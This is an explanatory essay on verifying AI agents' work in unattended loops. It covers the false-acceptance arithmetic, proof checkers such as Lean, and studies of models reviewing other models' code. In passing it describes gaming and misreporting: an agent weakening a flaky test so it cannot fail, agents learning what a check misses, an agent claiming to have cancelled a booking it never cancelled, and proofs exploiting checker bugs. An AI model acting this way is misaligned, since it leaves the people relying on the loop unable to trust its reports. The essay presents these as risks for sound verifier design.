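1. The agent produces acceptable work often enough. It doesn't have to succeed every time. If each attempt has an independent one-in-four chance, the first success takes four attempts on average. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, it takes a hundred.
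2. A check can tell good work from bad. Nobody reads each result as it arrives, so the loop acts on whatever the check reports. If the check accepts bad work, the loop stops too early, and if it rejects good work, the agent keeps changing something that was already right.
3. The agent can use a failed check to repair its work. In the flaky-test loop, the error message and the notes should make the second repair better than the first. Otherwise, another run is only another independent attempt.
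4. Passing the check stays tied to what the person wanted. A check can be accurate for honest attempts and still fail when an agent tries repeatedly to pass it. An agent could "repair" a flaky test by weakening it until it can't fail, and the tests would then pass without the fault being fixed.
5. The whole costs less than the alternative. The cost includes failed runs, checks, the time to build and maintain the loop, the review of its output and the damage from mistakes that get through. The alternative may be a person prompting an agent, a person doing the work by hand, or leaving it undone.

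## What a verifier can establish

A verifier judges whether an agent's work is correct. It can be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person, but not the agent that did the work. In an unattended loop, the verifier decides when the work is finished, so its errors directly affect the result. A passed check is stronger evidence of correct work when the verifier rarely accepts wrong work and the agent rarely produces it.

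### What "separate" can mean

Suppose an agent has edited auth.ts and reported that the login bug is gone. The least independent verifier is a second run of the same model with an empty context. This run isn't influenced by the reasoning behind the edit, but it may still misread the code in the same way. Different instructions, such as a request for inputs that break the login, change what the second run looks for. A different model, trained differently, may miss different errors.

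The verifier can also use different evidence. For example, a reviewer can try to log in to find out whether the agent's report is true. If it reads only the report, it can judge only whether the report is convincing. The evaluator behind Claude Code's /goal command reads only the agent's conversation. It can notice that the login tests never ran, but if the agent ran the wrong tests and described them as the right ones, the evaluator has little evidence that they were wrong.

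A mechanical check, such as a test suite, applies the same criteria every time and runs without a model, but those criteria still depend on whoever wrote the check. If an agent misunderstands a task and then writes both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

### Five levels of checking

Macedo sorts checks into five levels and assigns each of the fifty designs in the Loop Library to the level of its main check.

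| Level | Examples | Share of loops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deterministic test | A comparison with a known output, a program's success-or-failure code | 50% |
| 2. Rule | A linter, a required format, a policy on the text | 20% |
| 3. Delayed field result | Slow tests, a deployment, a customer's response | 6% |
| 4. Model judge | A model that scores the work against a rubric | 22% |
| 5. Person | Someone who approves the result | 2% |

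The first two levels suit unattended loops best because their checks run immediately and don't depend on anyone's opinion. Macedo warns designers, "do not pretend that level 4 is level 1". Most of the eleven loops that rely on a model judge add some protection, such as a separate critic. Goals that are purely a matter of taste, such as writing a great novel, fall outside the scheme because they give a loop no reproducible test for when to stop.

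The levels describe the kind of check and give little information about its accuracy. A deterministic test that covers three inputs gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict can be wrong. A careful person may be far more accurate, but Macedo puts people last because they supervise the loop rather than automate it. The shares come from one researcher's reading of one catalogue, and they describe designs, not measured runs. Macedo's most practical advice, which applies at any level, is to test the verifier first. Because a test that has never failed may be unable to fail, a test for a bug should fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code.

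### When checking is easier than making

Much of the appeal of loops comes from tasks where the agent has to search through many possibilities but the verifier has to check only one. For example, it takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only one multiplication to check the answer, 83 × 97. Similarly, the login repair requires reading unfamiliar code to find the fault, but running the tests takes seconds.

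Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fixing a flaky test may take one line, but confirming the fix can take dozens of clean runs. One example is enough to prove that a program has a security flaw, but proving that it has none requires a check that covers every possible input.

Mathematical proofs can take people months to check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Andrew Wiles presented his proof of the theorem in June 1993 and several mathematicians reviewed it intensively. Two months into the review, one question exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair.

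Writing a good check can also be hard, even for experts. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites the review behind SWE-bench Verified, in which 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions and discarded 68.3% overall. A year later, another audit found that the tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in the revised benchmark accepted wrong patches.

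### How much of the accepted work is right

Three numbers determine how far a loop's user can trust a passed check:

- *p* is the share of candidates (attempts at the task) that are right.
- *a* is the chance that the verifier accepts a right candidate.
- *b* is the chance that it accepts a wrong one, which is a false acceptance.

Of all candidates, a share *pa* is right and passes, and a share (1 − *p*)*b* is wrong and passes. The share of accepted work that is right is therefore

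*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The table applies this to 400 candidates, with *a* = 0.95 throughout.

| *p* | *b* | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted work that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 285 | 85 | 77% |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 285 | 5 | 98% |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 76 | 16 | 83% |

With *b* = 0.85, the verifier approves 95% of good work, which may look reassuring in a demonstration, but it also approves 85% of bad work. The share of accepted results that are correct is therefore only slightly above the 75% that was right before any check. Cutting *b* to 0.05 leaves about one error in 58 accepted results.

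Results accepted by the same verifier are much less reliable when the agent is weaker. If only a fifth of the candidates are right, about one accepted result in six is wrong, even though the verifier still catches 95% of the errors. For 98% of accepted results to be right again, *b* would have to fall to about 0.4%. A team that measures its verifier on easy tasks and then gives the loop harder ones can therefore get less reliable results even though the verifier hasn't changed.

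Rejecting right work has less effect on the share of accepted work that is right. If *a* falls from 0.95 to 0.45 in the second case, that share is still 96%, but the loop needs about twice as many attempts per accepted result.

### Retrying until something passes

A loop that retries until a candidate passes will usually end with an accepted result, but if the attempts at a task are independent, retrying doesn't make the accepted result more likely to be right. Let *q* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* be the chance that any one attempt passes. Attempt *k* can be the first to pass only if the previous *k* − 1 fail, which has probability (1 − *q*)^(*k* − 1). That factor is the same whether attempt *k* is right or wrong, so it cancels, and the share of right work among first passes is always *pa*/*q*, the formula above.

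Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the corresponding result for the whole process. After up to *N* attempts, the chance of ending with right work is

(*pa*/*q*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*).

This grows with *N* but never exceeds *pa*/*q*. In the third case, one attempt gives a 19% chance of accepted right work, a 4% chance of accepted wrong work and a 77% chance of no result. With up to ten attempts, the chance of accepted right work rises to 77%, the chance of accepted wrong work rises to 16%, and the chance of no result falls to 7%. Retrying turns most of the empty results into right ones, but it also makes a wrong result four times as likely.

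The share of accepted work that is right can even fall with more attempts when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at half of its tasks and on only 1% at the other half, with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.05. After one attempt at each task, 92% of the accepted work is right, because nearly all of it comes from the easy half. If the loop keeps going until every task has passed, only 57% is right, because most of the hard tasks pass with wrong work. Limiting attempts therefore reduces the share of accepted work that is wrong, as well as spending.

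Real tasks vary in how hard they are for a model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved maths problems in 27% of its attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. According to Iyengar, the actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made the general argument two years earlier in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) and tested it on short programming problems. They let models retry until their code passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the passing code. Weaker models had more wrong solutions among their passes. Part of this follows from the formula, since a lower *p* means there are more wrong solutions that could pass. Some models could not have matched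 a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

They also calculated the best number of attempts if a right solution earned one point and a wrong one lost up to eight. It was often below ten, even if computing was free. For weak models and heavily penalized errors it could be zero, meaning the loop wasn't worth using. The models are old and the problems short, so the exact numbers won't carry over to current agents, but the argument holds for any *b* above zero.

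Attempts in an outer loop are rarely fully independent, because each run can use the error messages and notes from the previous one. Good feedback raises *p* on later attempts, which raises the share of accepted work that is correct. Feedback can also raise *b*, if the agent learns what the check misses.

### When maker and checker make the same mistakes

The value of *b* depends on both the verifier and the agent. It is the chance that the verifier accepts that agent's wrong work, so it rises when the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewing model accepts 5% of ordinary errors, but 30% of the agent's errors come from a misreading of the task that the reviewer shares, and it accepts all of those. Then *b* = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.335. With *p* = 0.75, the share of accepted work that is right falls from 98% to 89%. Testing the reviewer on errors from other sources would not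 have revealed the problem.

Two different models can fail on many of the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the maths problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B solved. Model judges can also make the same mistakes. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

This limits how much a panel of judges can add. Suppose each judge accepts 90% of right answers and 24% of wrong ones. If the judges err independently, a majority of three accepts only about 15% of wrong answers. Now suppose instead that 30% of the wrong answers are deceptive, and that each judge accepts a deceptive answer 80% of the time but never accepts any other wrong answer. Each judge still accepts 24% of wrong answers, but a majority of three accepts about 27%. If half of all answers are right, 79% of the answers a single judge accepts are right.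 Using a majority of three raises that share to 87% if the judges err independently, but lowers it to 78% if they are all prone to accept the same deceptive answers.

According to Iyengar, with many attempts, a majority vote among judges lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct exactly when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real model judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. Extra judges are therefore worth testing on a sample of work whose correctness is already known. A verifier that uses different evidence, such as a program that runs the code, is more likely to catch errors that all the judges miss.

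### Proof checkers

Formal proof is the strictest case because *b* is close to zero. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and theorems it has already accepted. With such a checker, even a very unreliable agent is useful. If 1% of its attempts are right and the checker accepts one wrong attempt in a million, 99.99% of the accepted work is right, though the failed attempts still take time and money.

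In August 2026, Anthropic used Lean to check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems in the final proof. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The work on each intermediate theorem went roughly like this:

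1. An agent writes a precise statement and adds it to a shared graph, which records the theorems that depend on it.
2. Other agents usually check whether the statement is true as written. This caught several false statements before anyone spent time on them.
3. An agent writes a proof, and Lean accepts or rejects it.
4. Once Lean accepts the proof, other agents can use the theorem in theirs.

If the model reviewers in the second step let a false statement through, the agents would waste effort on it, but Lean would not accept a proof of it. Lean's check alone was not enough to make the project succeed. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic credits the shared graph, part of a platform called Prove2Me, with solving that problem.

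The company Axiom Math followed in October with a larger theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

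Both teams translated known mathematics, so the agents had a published argument to follow. The translation still exposed errors that human readers had missed. Most of the errors in the classification were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. One concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument and used a different one.

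Even a proof checker can accept something false. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) announces a fix for a kernel bug that could have let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug outside the kernel, since fixed, that made a nonsense proof appear valid, although a list of the axioms the proof used revealed the problem.

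The Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, therefore recommends stronger checks for any proof that might be deceptive, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Its section *Validating a Lean Proof* describes comparator, a tool that builds the proof in a sandbox, confirms that it proves exactly the statement in a trusted file, and can run it through several independently written kernels. With several kernels, a bug can let a bad proof through only if it affects all of them. Anthropic used comparator and a second outside checker, and found that the Fermat proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

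### Whether the statement says what was meant

The kernel can establish that a proof proves a statement, but a person still has to decide whether the statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by a mathematician Anthropic asked to examine its proof, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct and compiles but is false. It covers all natural numbers, which include zero in Lean, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

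No valid proof of that version can exist, so someone would notice the slip as soon as they tried to prove it. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the check can succeed without revealing it. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every number that is both even and odd is prime, since no such numbers exist.

This risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is one line long, and comparator matched it to an expert-checked version in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. The classification is harder to judge because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them outside Mathlib. Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and considered Axiom's successful proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

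That is good evidence against many kinds of error. If a definition left out a group that belongs on the list, the theorem would be false and the proof should have failed. But a definition that included too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof is weaker evidence against that kind of error.

Sometimes the formal statement isn't the result the paper advertises. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had promised only that some code went with each of these papers, so it would be the reader's mistake to take "checked in Lean" to cover everything. Formal checking is still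 valuable. Three papers have since been retracted over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

People also have to run the check, which isn't always easy. When Xena's author tried to compile the Fermat proof, the computer ran out of memory, and the author made no judgement until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Letting an agent write the verifier

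Most work has no formal statement, and often no tests either. A person can write a verifier for each task, but this is slow. Veritas, a system from ByteDance and the University of Illinois Chicago, gives the job to an agent. The agent sees the task and the starting files or data. It doesn't see a reference solution or any attempt at the task, because no attempt exists yet. The procedure has four steps:

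1. Software prepares the task and tells the agent what evidence the verifier will receive, such as a conversation and the contents of a database before and after.
2. The agent writes the verifier as a program.
3. The software tries the program out. If it crashes, or accepts something known to be wrong, such as a starting state in which nobody has done any work, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it.
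4. Later, the verifier judges real attempts and returns a pass, a fail or no verdict.

Veritas adds three kinds of guidance to an ordinary coding agent. The first is a description of the evidence, including a rule that the state of the environment takes precedence over what the agent being checked says it did. An airline agent can claim to have cancelled a booking without doing so, and only the database shows whether it did. The second is a library of 19,603 rules. When the verifier will see the conversation, the coding agent can search this library for obligations that a task leaves unstated. A refund, for example, may require the customer's confirmation first. The third is a set of nine short principles, under which the coding agent should check outcomes, ignore details that the task leaves open, and make each check as loose as possible while still catching wrong work.

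In one scientific task, plain OpenCode (the harness that Veritas extends) wrote a verifier that checked only a program's interface. That verifier accepted a placeholder that always reported damage at the centre of a plate. The Veritas verifier placed damage at known points and rejected the placeholder.

Zhang and colleagues compared the generated verifiers with the official ones on benchmark tasks whose official verifiers they had first tested. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and counted a missing verdict as an error. If both sets of verifiers pass half of the attempts, a kappa of 0.79 means that they agree on about 89% of attempts. All the harnesses in the table used the same model, GLM-5.2.

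| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven other harnesses | Worst of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.47 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| TB-Science | 0.55 | 0.47 | −0.20 |

Some of the low scores come from harnesses that failed to deliver a working verifier. Veritas leads on all four benchmarks, but its smallest lead is 0.03 and most comparisons rest on a single run. The advantage also depends on the model, since with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Codex did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

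The generated verifiers err mainly by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, those from Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, while the official verifiers more often erred by accepting incorrect work. Adding checks can make verifiers reject even more correct work. Without the nine principles, the agent wrote more checks on τ²-bench and rejected more correct attempts, and its score fell from 0.79 to 0.25.

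According to the acceptance formula, excessive strictness in a verifier does less harm than leniency if the loop starts afresh after each rejection. Strictness does more harm in a loop that revises the same work, because the revision may spoil a correct result. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested generated verifiers inside a loop. Most of the attempts they used were constructed, for example by corrupting a correct output, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot. If the same model writes the verifier and later does the task, it may misread the instructions the same way both times.

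## Whether one model can check another's work

When a loop has no test suite or proof checker, developers often use a second model as the verifier. The case for leaving such a loop unattended depends on whether the second model can tell good work from bad (premise 2) and whether the agent can use a rejection to fix its work (premise 3).

### Early findings on self-correction and self-preference

The simplest check is to ask a model to review its own answer. Parashar and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, including *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, for the finding that this turns correct answers into wrong ones when the model gets no outside feedback. The review adds no information about the task, so the model may change a right answer as readily as a wrong one.

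Researchers have found that models used as judges score their own output higher than other models' output. That alone doesn't prove bias, since the judge's answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgements of their quality. The bias persists in newer models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest, placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions.

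### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested what happens when nobody checks an agent's work between requests. The two Amazon researchers built BOBA-Bench from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. It has 280 chains of 20 requests each. Claude models wrote most of the requests, based on tests that the project's developers had added at that point, and the tests themselves stayed hidden from the agent. A chain runs like this:

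1. The agent receives a request in a fresh conversation, along with the repository as the previous request left it.
2. It edits the code, runs whatever tests it likes, and submits the work when it judges the request complete.
3. Grading software in a separate container runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. The agent doesn't see the result.
4. The next request follows, whether or not the work was right.

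This resembles Huntley's Ralph loop, except that the agent works through a fixed list of requests instead of a plan it updates. Work that fails its hidden tests is a silent miss, because the agent reported it as finished and nothing flagged it.

Ten models attempted every chain eight times. They succeeded on about 95% of single requests when they started from the developers' own code. But only 51% of chain attempts ended with a repository that passed every hidden test, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Only 39% of attempts did so without missing a request or breaking an earlier feature along the way.

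Much of this drop would occur even if requests failed independently. If each request had a 95% chance of success, all twenty would succeed 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), close to the measured 39%. Cuadron and Gupta found that a constant rate of first failures predicts the stricter figure to within 3 points for every model. The fall from 95% to 51% is therefore not evidence that mistakes spread from one request to the next.

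### How a missed mistake spreads

Better evidence comes from experiments that changed the existing code a model had to build on. Cuadron and Gupta first tested whether agents write code that is hard to extend. They gave models the same request on the developers' code and on the agent's own code, using only agent code that had passed every hidden test so far. This agent code was nearly as good a base as the developers' code. Across eleven models, success on it averaged 1 point lower, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

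The result was different when the request built on a silent miss. The table shows how often the next request failed its own tests, excluding failures left over from the earlier miss.

| Model | After verified work | After a silent miss | Same requests as after the miss, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

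Missed mistakes seem to make later ones more likely, but comparing the first two columns overstates this effect for Fable 5 and Astra, because the requests that follow a miss tend to be harder for them even on sound code. In the last two columns, which compare the same requests, the gap is 8.7 points for Fable 5, which could be due to chance, 15.0 for Astra and 19.4 for Kimi K3.

Agents often break their own earlier work. In one chain of requests, GPT-5.6 had to extend two decorators (markers that add behaviour to a function) that it had written for the previous request. It saw in the project's history that the previous commit had introduced them, concluded that there was no established behaviour to preserve, and redesigned them. Two of the earlier request's hidden tests then failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain. Only 14–33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed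 again.

The agents' own tests gave little protection against failure. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that passed their last local test run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Cuadron and Gupta explain that agents test what they wrote, which may differ from what was requested.

Some of the failures come from the benchmark itself. Because the new tests stay hidden, outdated ones remain in the repository. In one chain, Fable 5 found two old tests failing and changed the code to satisfy them, which undid two earlier requests. Outside a benchmark, whoever changed that behaviour would normally have updated the tests. When a model re-examined doubtful cases, it attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the written request or conflicted with it. Still, for nearly all the doubtful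 requests, at least one other model or attempt had passed from a correct starting point.

The projects are also small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start, and no person has reviewed the model-written requests. The main runs used mini-SWE-agent, and switching to three other harnesses, including Codex, didn't raise completion for any of the four models tested on a subset of 58 chains.

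### Models as code reviewers

A second agent could review each change before the next request. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. Each wrong one had a correct counterpart that the same model had written for the same request. Reviewers weren't told which model had written the code, but they could write and run tests before deciding.

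Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven models were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The table shows the most accurate reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, and three others.

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% |
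| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% |

By the acceptance formula, if 95% of the incoming work is right, review by Opus 5.5 would raise that share only to about 96%.

This was a hard test because the wrong implementations had few obvious mistakes left. The agents that wrote them had submitted them all as finished, often after their own tests had passed. The reviewers ran tests of their own in 94–98% of cases, but these tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 2–13% of the pairs, depending on the reviewer.

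The three GPT models were much more lenient with their own code, even though it was not labelled as theirs. They accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of other models' wrong implementations. They also rejected fewer of their own correct ones. This may be more because a model repeats its own misreadings when it checks the code than because it favours its own work, but either way it is a reason not to use the same model to write code and check it.

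A study of a single well-known project found more favorable results for AI reviewers. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were classed as wrong after stricter tests and a later recheck of the labels. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The models could run code but had no internet access.

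At low effort, the reviewers accepted 65–78% of the wrong patches. At high effort, Opus accepted 45%, Sonnet 49% and Haiku 51%, and they rejected only 6–11% of the correct ones. If 17% of incoming patches were wrong, review by Opus at high effort would usefully reduce the error rate, but about 9% of the accepted patches would still be wrong.

The true error rate could be lower. A model compared the stricter tests with the original issues and judged that the issue required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches. For 32 others, it judged that the issue did not require that behaviour, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose agent harness uses this kind of review, which makes their modest results more credible than glowing ones would have been.

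Reviewers do better when asked to point out bugs than when asked to decide whether to accept a change. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that developers later confirmed. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5, named the bug in one of its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. Results were much worse on a company's private code, where finding more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

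These comments could help a programmer, who can ignore the mistaken ones. A loop, though, has to accept or reject the code, and this benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent raises a false alarm on sound code, because every change in it contains a known bug. The agents also had five chances to name each bug.

On short, self-contained programs, the more common error is rejecting correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models that judged code against a written specification without running tests often rejected correct programs, and that richer prompts could make this worse. A replication, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), used benchmarks with audited labels. Its six reviewers wrongly accepted about 1% of faulty programs and rejected 10.6% of correct ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, they rejected 16.0%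 of correct programs and caught hardly any more faulty ones. Asking for a fix may encourage a reviewer to find faults in correct code.

### Checks during the work and after it

The timing of a check also seems to matter. Vestrum, the system by Parashar and colleagues, improves an existing harness from a few practice runs. It tried checks at several points and kept those that raised the score. Two of its benchmarks, AMA-Bench and LoCoMo, test whether an agent can answer questions about long records.

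On AMA-Bench, one check compared each note with its source when the agent stored the note. During development, it examined 18 notes and repaired 17. An auditor then compared every finished answer with the raw record. It rewrote 82 of 120 answers, which corrected 5 wrong ones and made 9 correct ones wrong. On LoCoMo, a similar auditor changed 22 answers, improving 2 and making 6 worse. In three of the six, it replaced a correct answer with a statement that the material couldn't confirm it.

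A more cautious auditor did better. It checked only questions about counts and states, and was told to keep the draft answer unless the record contradicted it. It changed 12 answers, correcting 6 and introducing errors in 4.

Parashar and colleagues also switched off the earlier checks in the final test. The score fell from 75.1% to 73.2% on LoCoMo, and from 70.8 to 64.1 points on part of UltraHorizon, where agents must discover hidden rules. Each drop was about half of Vestrum's gain over the original harness.

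The evidence against final audits is weaker because the counts are small and the development runs used GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are much less capable than today's best models. On LoCoMo, a version with two auditors scored higher overall than the version the system kept (82.2% against 80.3%), although other differences between the runs may explain this. Early checks can also be too strict. A first version of the UltraHorizon check required so much evidence that the agent could submit an answer in only 2 of 6 practice runs.

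VeriLoop audited finished work with much better results. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoop*, froze 16 folders of work by AI research agents, each containing scripts, logs and a report. Seven had a serious defect. The system checked them in two layers:

1. Ordinary programs compared the numbers in the report with the logs and searched the scripts for warning signs, such as results typed in by hand. They blocked five of the seven defective folders, though one of them for an unrelated reason.
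2. A second model read the files without being able to change them. It had a list of the kinds of defect to look for. With Codex as the reviewer, this layer caught all seven defects by itself and approved all nine sound folders, with the same verdicts in three repeats.

One script divided some of the errors by the size of the whole sample. The programs missed this because the report accurately copied the wrong result from the log. Codex noticed the faulty formula, but Claude Sonnet missed it in all six attempts, so not every reviewer got a perfect score.

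Combining both layers also caught all seven defects, but it wrongly blocked two sound folders because the programs flagged numbers that had a legitimate explanation. Yang, Shi and colleagues therefore suggest passing such flags to the reviewing model as evidence instead of blocking the work outright.

Codex caught all seven defects, but seven are too few for a reliable estimate of its detection rate. The 95% interval runs from 65% to 100%. The researchers had planted five of the seven. They also changed one folder's label from defective to sound after an audit, and under the original label Codex caught seven of eight. A test on new material produced no defective work, so it measured only false alarms.

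### What the checker could see and run

The table compares how reviewers performed with different kinds of evidence. It leaves out Vestrum's auditors, which rewrote answers instead of accepting or rejecting them.

| Study | What the reviewer had | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* | A short program and its specification | 1% | 11% |
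| Cuadron and Gupta | A request and a repository; could run its own tests | 40–95% | 1–58% |
| Shen and colleagues, high effort | An issue and a repository; could run its own tests | 45–51% | 6–11% |
| Yang, Shi and colleagues, Codex | Scripts, logs, a report and a list of defect types | 0 of 7 | 0 of 9 |

In VeriLoop, the folder already contained the evidence of a defect, so a reviewer could compare the report with a log or read the faulty formula. In BOBA-Bench, the reviewer had to work out from the request what correct code should do, which the model that wrote the code had just got wrong. Running code didn't solve this, because the reviewer's own tests could be based on the same misreading.

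Vestrum's results show that access to evidence isn't enough either. Its AMA-Bench auditor could read the entire raw record and still did more harm than good. The successful check had the narrower job of deciding whether one note agreed with its source.

These studies also differ in their models and tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of evidence. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested that effect more directly by keeping the reviewer the same and changing the evidence it was given. Six models, most of them older or smaller, reviewed patches by GPT-5.4. The most common fault was an omission.

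In one example, to resolve an issue, an agent had to make Django reject any value other than true or false in one type of search. The agent added a test and a check that the value was in the list (True, False). But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the check still accepts 1. A reviewer who only reads the patch can easily miss this, while running it with the value 1 exposes the fault.

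The reviewers missed most faults of this kind when they saw only the patch. The smallest model accepted all nine faulty patches in one set, and GPT-4.1 caught 27%. Adding organised but unchecked notes about what might be missing made the reviewers more likely to reject any patch, faulty or not. With the notes, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty patches but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones.

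Giving the reviewers the official test results improved both rates for five of the six, and two reviewers correctly judged all 122 patches. But the same tests had determined which patches counted as correct, so this practically gave the reviewers the answers. The experiment shows that even a weak model can use decisive evidence when it is provided, but does not show that the model can find such evidence itself.

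Guo and colleagues then replaced the official results with evidence that a real project could produce. A model wrote new tests, and the system kept only those that failed on the unpatched code. With these tests and a static check for errors, the reviewer caught 76% of the faulty patches but rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. Most of the false alarms came from cases that the automatic checks had left undecided. For premise 2, this suggests that the main difficulty is getting a dependable check, more than finding a model to read its result.

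### Using a failed check

Premise 3 assumes that an agent can repair its work after a rejection. Cuadron and Gupta tested this using the hidden tests as a perfect verifier. After a silent miss, they told the agent that its work had failed but not why, and gave it one chance to repair it.

They used two setups that measure success differently. In the main one, the repair takes place in a fresh conversation, and a chain counts as complete if the final repository passes every test. When the message followed every failed request except the last, the average completion rate rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it could be due to chance. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which a working feature broke, by 3 to 9 points, probably because the agent had to relearn the code before changing it.

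In the other setup, the agent continues in the same conversation where it made the mistake, and a chain is complete only if every request passes before the next one begins. Here the message raised completion by 8 to 16 percentage points for five models. Fable 5 went from 65.7% to 77.5%, and Kimi K3 from 48.2% to at least 56.1%.

More specific feedback helped in both setups. The table shows the share of misses repaired. The two setups used different models, so the columns don't show which setup is better.

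| Feedback | Same conversation: GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 | Fresh conversation: Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Verification failed", once | 30%, 30% | 17%, 13% |
| Names of the failing tests, once | 46%, 47% | 45%, 37% |
| "Verification failed", repeated | 54%, 59% after eight rounds | 29%, 14% after four rounds |

In a fresh conversation, naming the failing tests once worked better than repeating the bare message four times. It also led the agent to change more code, and these repairs broke a working feature in about 12% of rounds, compared with 5–7% for the bare message. More than half of the misses remained after one round with the names.

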